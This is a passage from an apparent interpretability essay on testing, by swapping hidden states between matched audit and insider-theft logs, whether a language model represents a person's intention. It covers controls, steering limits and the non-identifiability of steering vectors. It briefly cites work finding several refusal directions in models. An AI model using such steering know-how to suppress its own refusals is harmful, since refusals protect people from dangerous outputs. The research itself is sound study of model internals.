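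The experimenter next looks for a candidate state. The text is identical from the command onwards, so any difference between the hidden states there must come from the earlier clue. Using only half of the pairs, the experimenter can calculate the difference of means or, as Steele and colleagues did, search for a small set of directions. They should try many layers and positions, because the position that works can vary between models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) studied how models plan rhymes and found that the position where a swap worked moved from the last word of a line to the line break in Gemma 3 27B but stayed at the last word in two other large models.

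On the remaining pairs, the experimenter puts the theft log's candidate state into the audit log and asks five questions, each in a separate run.

| Question | Before the swap | After the swap, if the state represents her intention | After the swap, if it only affects the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this an audit or a theft? | Audit | Theft | Theft |
| What will she do next? | Save the list with the audit records | Copy files from A | Save the list with the audit records |
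| Why did she want the list? | To record who has administrator rights | To find out who might notice the copying | To record who has administrator rights |
| What does the command do? | Lists the accounts with administrator rights on A | The same | The same |
| Does her ticket cover A? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The swap succeeds only if the first three answers change and the last two don't. If the account of the command changes too, the experimenter has disturbed the model's understanding of the event. If the answer about the ticket changes, the state may represent authorisation instead. The reverse swap, from audit to theft log, should change the first three answers back.

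The audit checklist is still in the recipient's text after the swap. If the model rereads the log at every word, as Sen Sharma and colleagues found with task lists, it may recover the original intention halfway through its explanation. To prevent this, the experimenter would have to repeat the swap at each new word or also change what the model reads from the earlier part of the log.

These experiments need several controls. A random direction of the same length shows how much any disturbance changes the answers. The difference in means between two random groups of logs is a stricter control because it resembles the variation the model normally encounters. To control for wording, the experimenter can swap states between two audits that use different commands for the same list, which should change nothing. A theft log should also work equally well as a donor whether it uses the PowerShell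 command or `net localgroup`. The donor log should come from a different server and technician, so that if the model starts to mention the donor's names, the experimenter can tell that the swap has copied details of the text.

The last control is the harmfulness direction. If adding it changes all the same answers, the candidate state may only represent harm. The technician with the faulty window would help test this, because she could do damage by running the command on the wrong server but is honestly trying to do the audit. A swap from her log should not make the model predict a theft.

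*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs identical questions with different motives, and these pairs could be used in a similar experiment on requesters. For example, the person who asks how to make a fire without matches is either preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence. But the text states the motive, so the model wouldn't have to infer it.

### How far such results could go

A model may use intention even if a swap fails to change its behavior. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout of hidden states predicted fairly well how decided an agent was about its next action (a rank correlation of 0.77, against 0.64 for a baseline that used only length). But replacing a small part of those hidden states never produced the intended change of action, and replacing all of them over the last 12 tokens of the agent's reasoning produced it in only 20.8%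 of cases at the best layer. The model may still use the information elsewhere or in another form, so the paper rightly doesn't conclude that it is unused. Models also have other mechanisms they can fall back on. When Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked the 122 heads, the model still did most of its tasks, and its performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250.

A successful swap can also be misleading, because steering may push a hidden state far outside its normal range. The answer then shows how the later layers respond to a state that no log would cause. Whole-state swaps are safer, but a partial swap can still combine two halves that never occur together. Steele and colleagues report such a problem in the Qwen models, where a control changed some answers that it should have left unchanged. They also removed a direction from an ordinary run, which is a useful check because it adds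 nothing from another input. In the security experiment, an unchanged answer about the command's function would also give some reassurance.

Even a reliable effect doesn't identify one direction as *the* representation of an intention. Suppose that an answer depends on the hidden state only through *w*·*h*. Steering along *v* changes this quantity by *αw*·*v*. If *u* is any direction at right angles to *w*, then

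*w*·(*v* + *u*) = *w*·*v*,

so steering along *v* + *u* has exactly the same effect. With 4,096 numbers in a hidden state, there are 4,095 independent choices of *u*. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found this in practice in two models, where many different vectors produced equivalent behaviour. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found several distinct refusal directions that gave similar refusal rates and mainly changed how the model expressed its refusal. Asking several questions about each log narrows the choice, because a direction then has to produce the right combination of answers, but it probably won't leave only one.

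Explanations of why steering works need their own tests. In an abstract in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Chulo and Joshi report that steering raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on questions about belief from 32.5% to 46.7%. Probes showed more activity related to emotion afterwards, and the researchers conclude that emotional processing caused the improvement. But the two changes may have occurred together without one causing the other. To show causation, the researchers would have to block the emotional activity and see whether the improvement disappeared.

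Outsiders can run these experiments only on models with public weights. They can test a closed model's answers, but only its developer can change its hidden states. Zhao and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and warn that their findings may not apply to larger ones. Prakash and colleagues did study a model with 405 billion, so size alone does not rule out such experiments. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and they may write the actor's intention in that text and then read it back. In the study of the belief-action gap, changing the written reasoning strongly affected the agents' actions, while changing the hidden states had little effect. To test such a model, the experimenter would have to edit the written reasoning as well as swap the hidden states.
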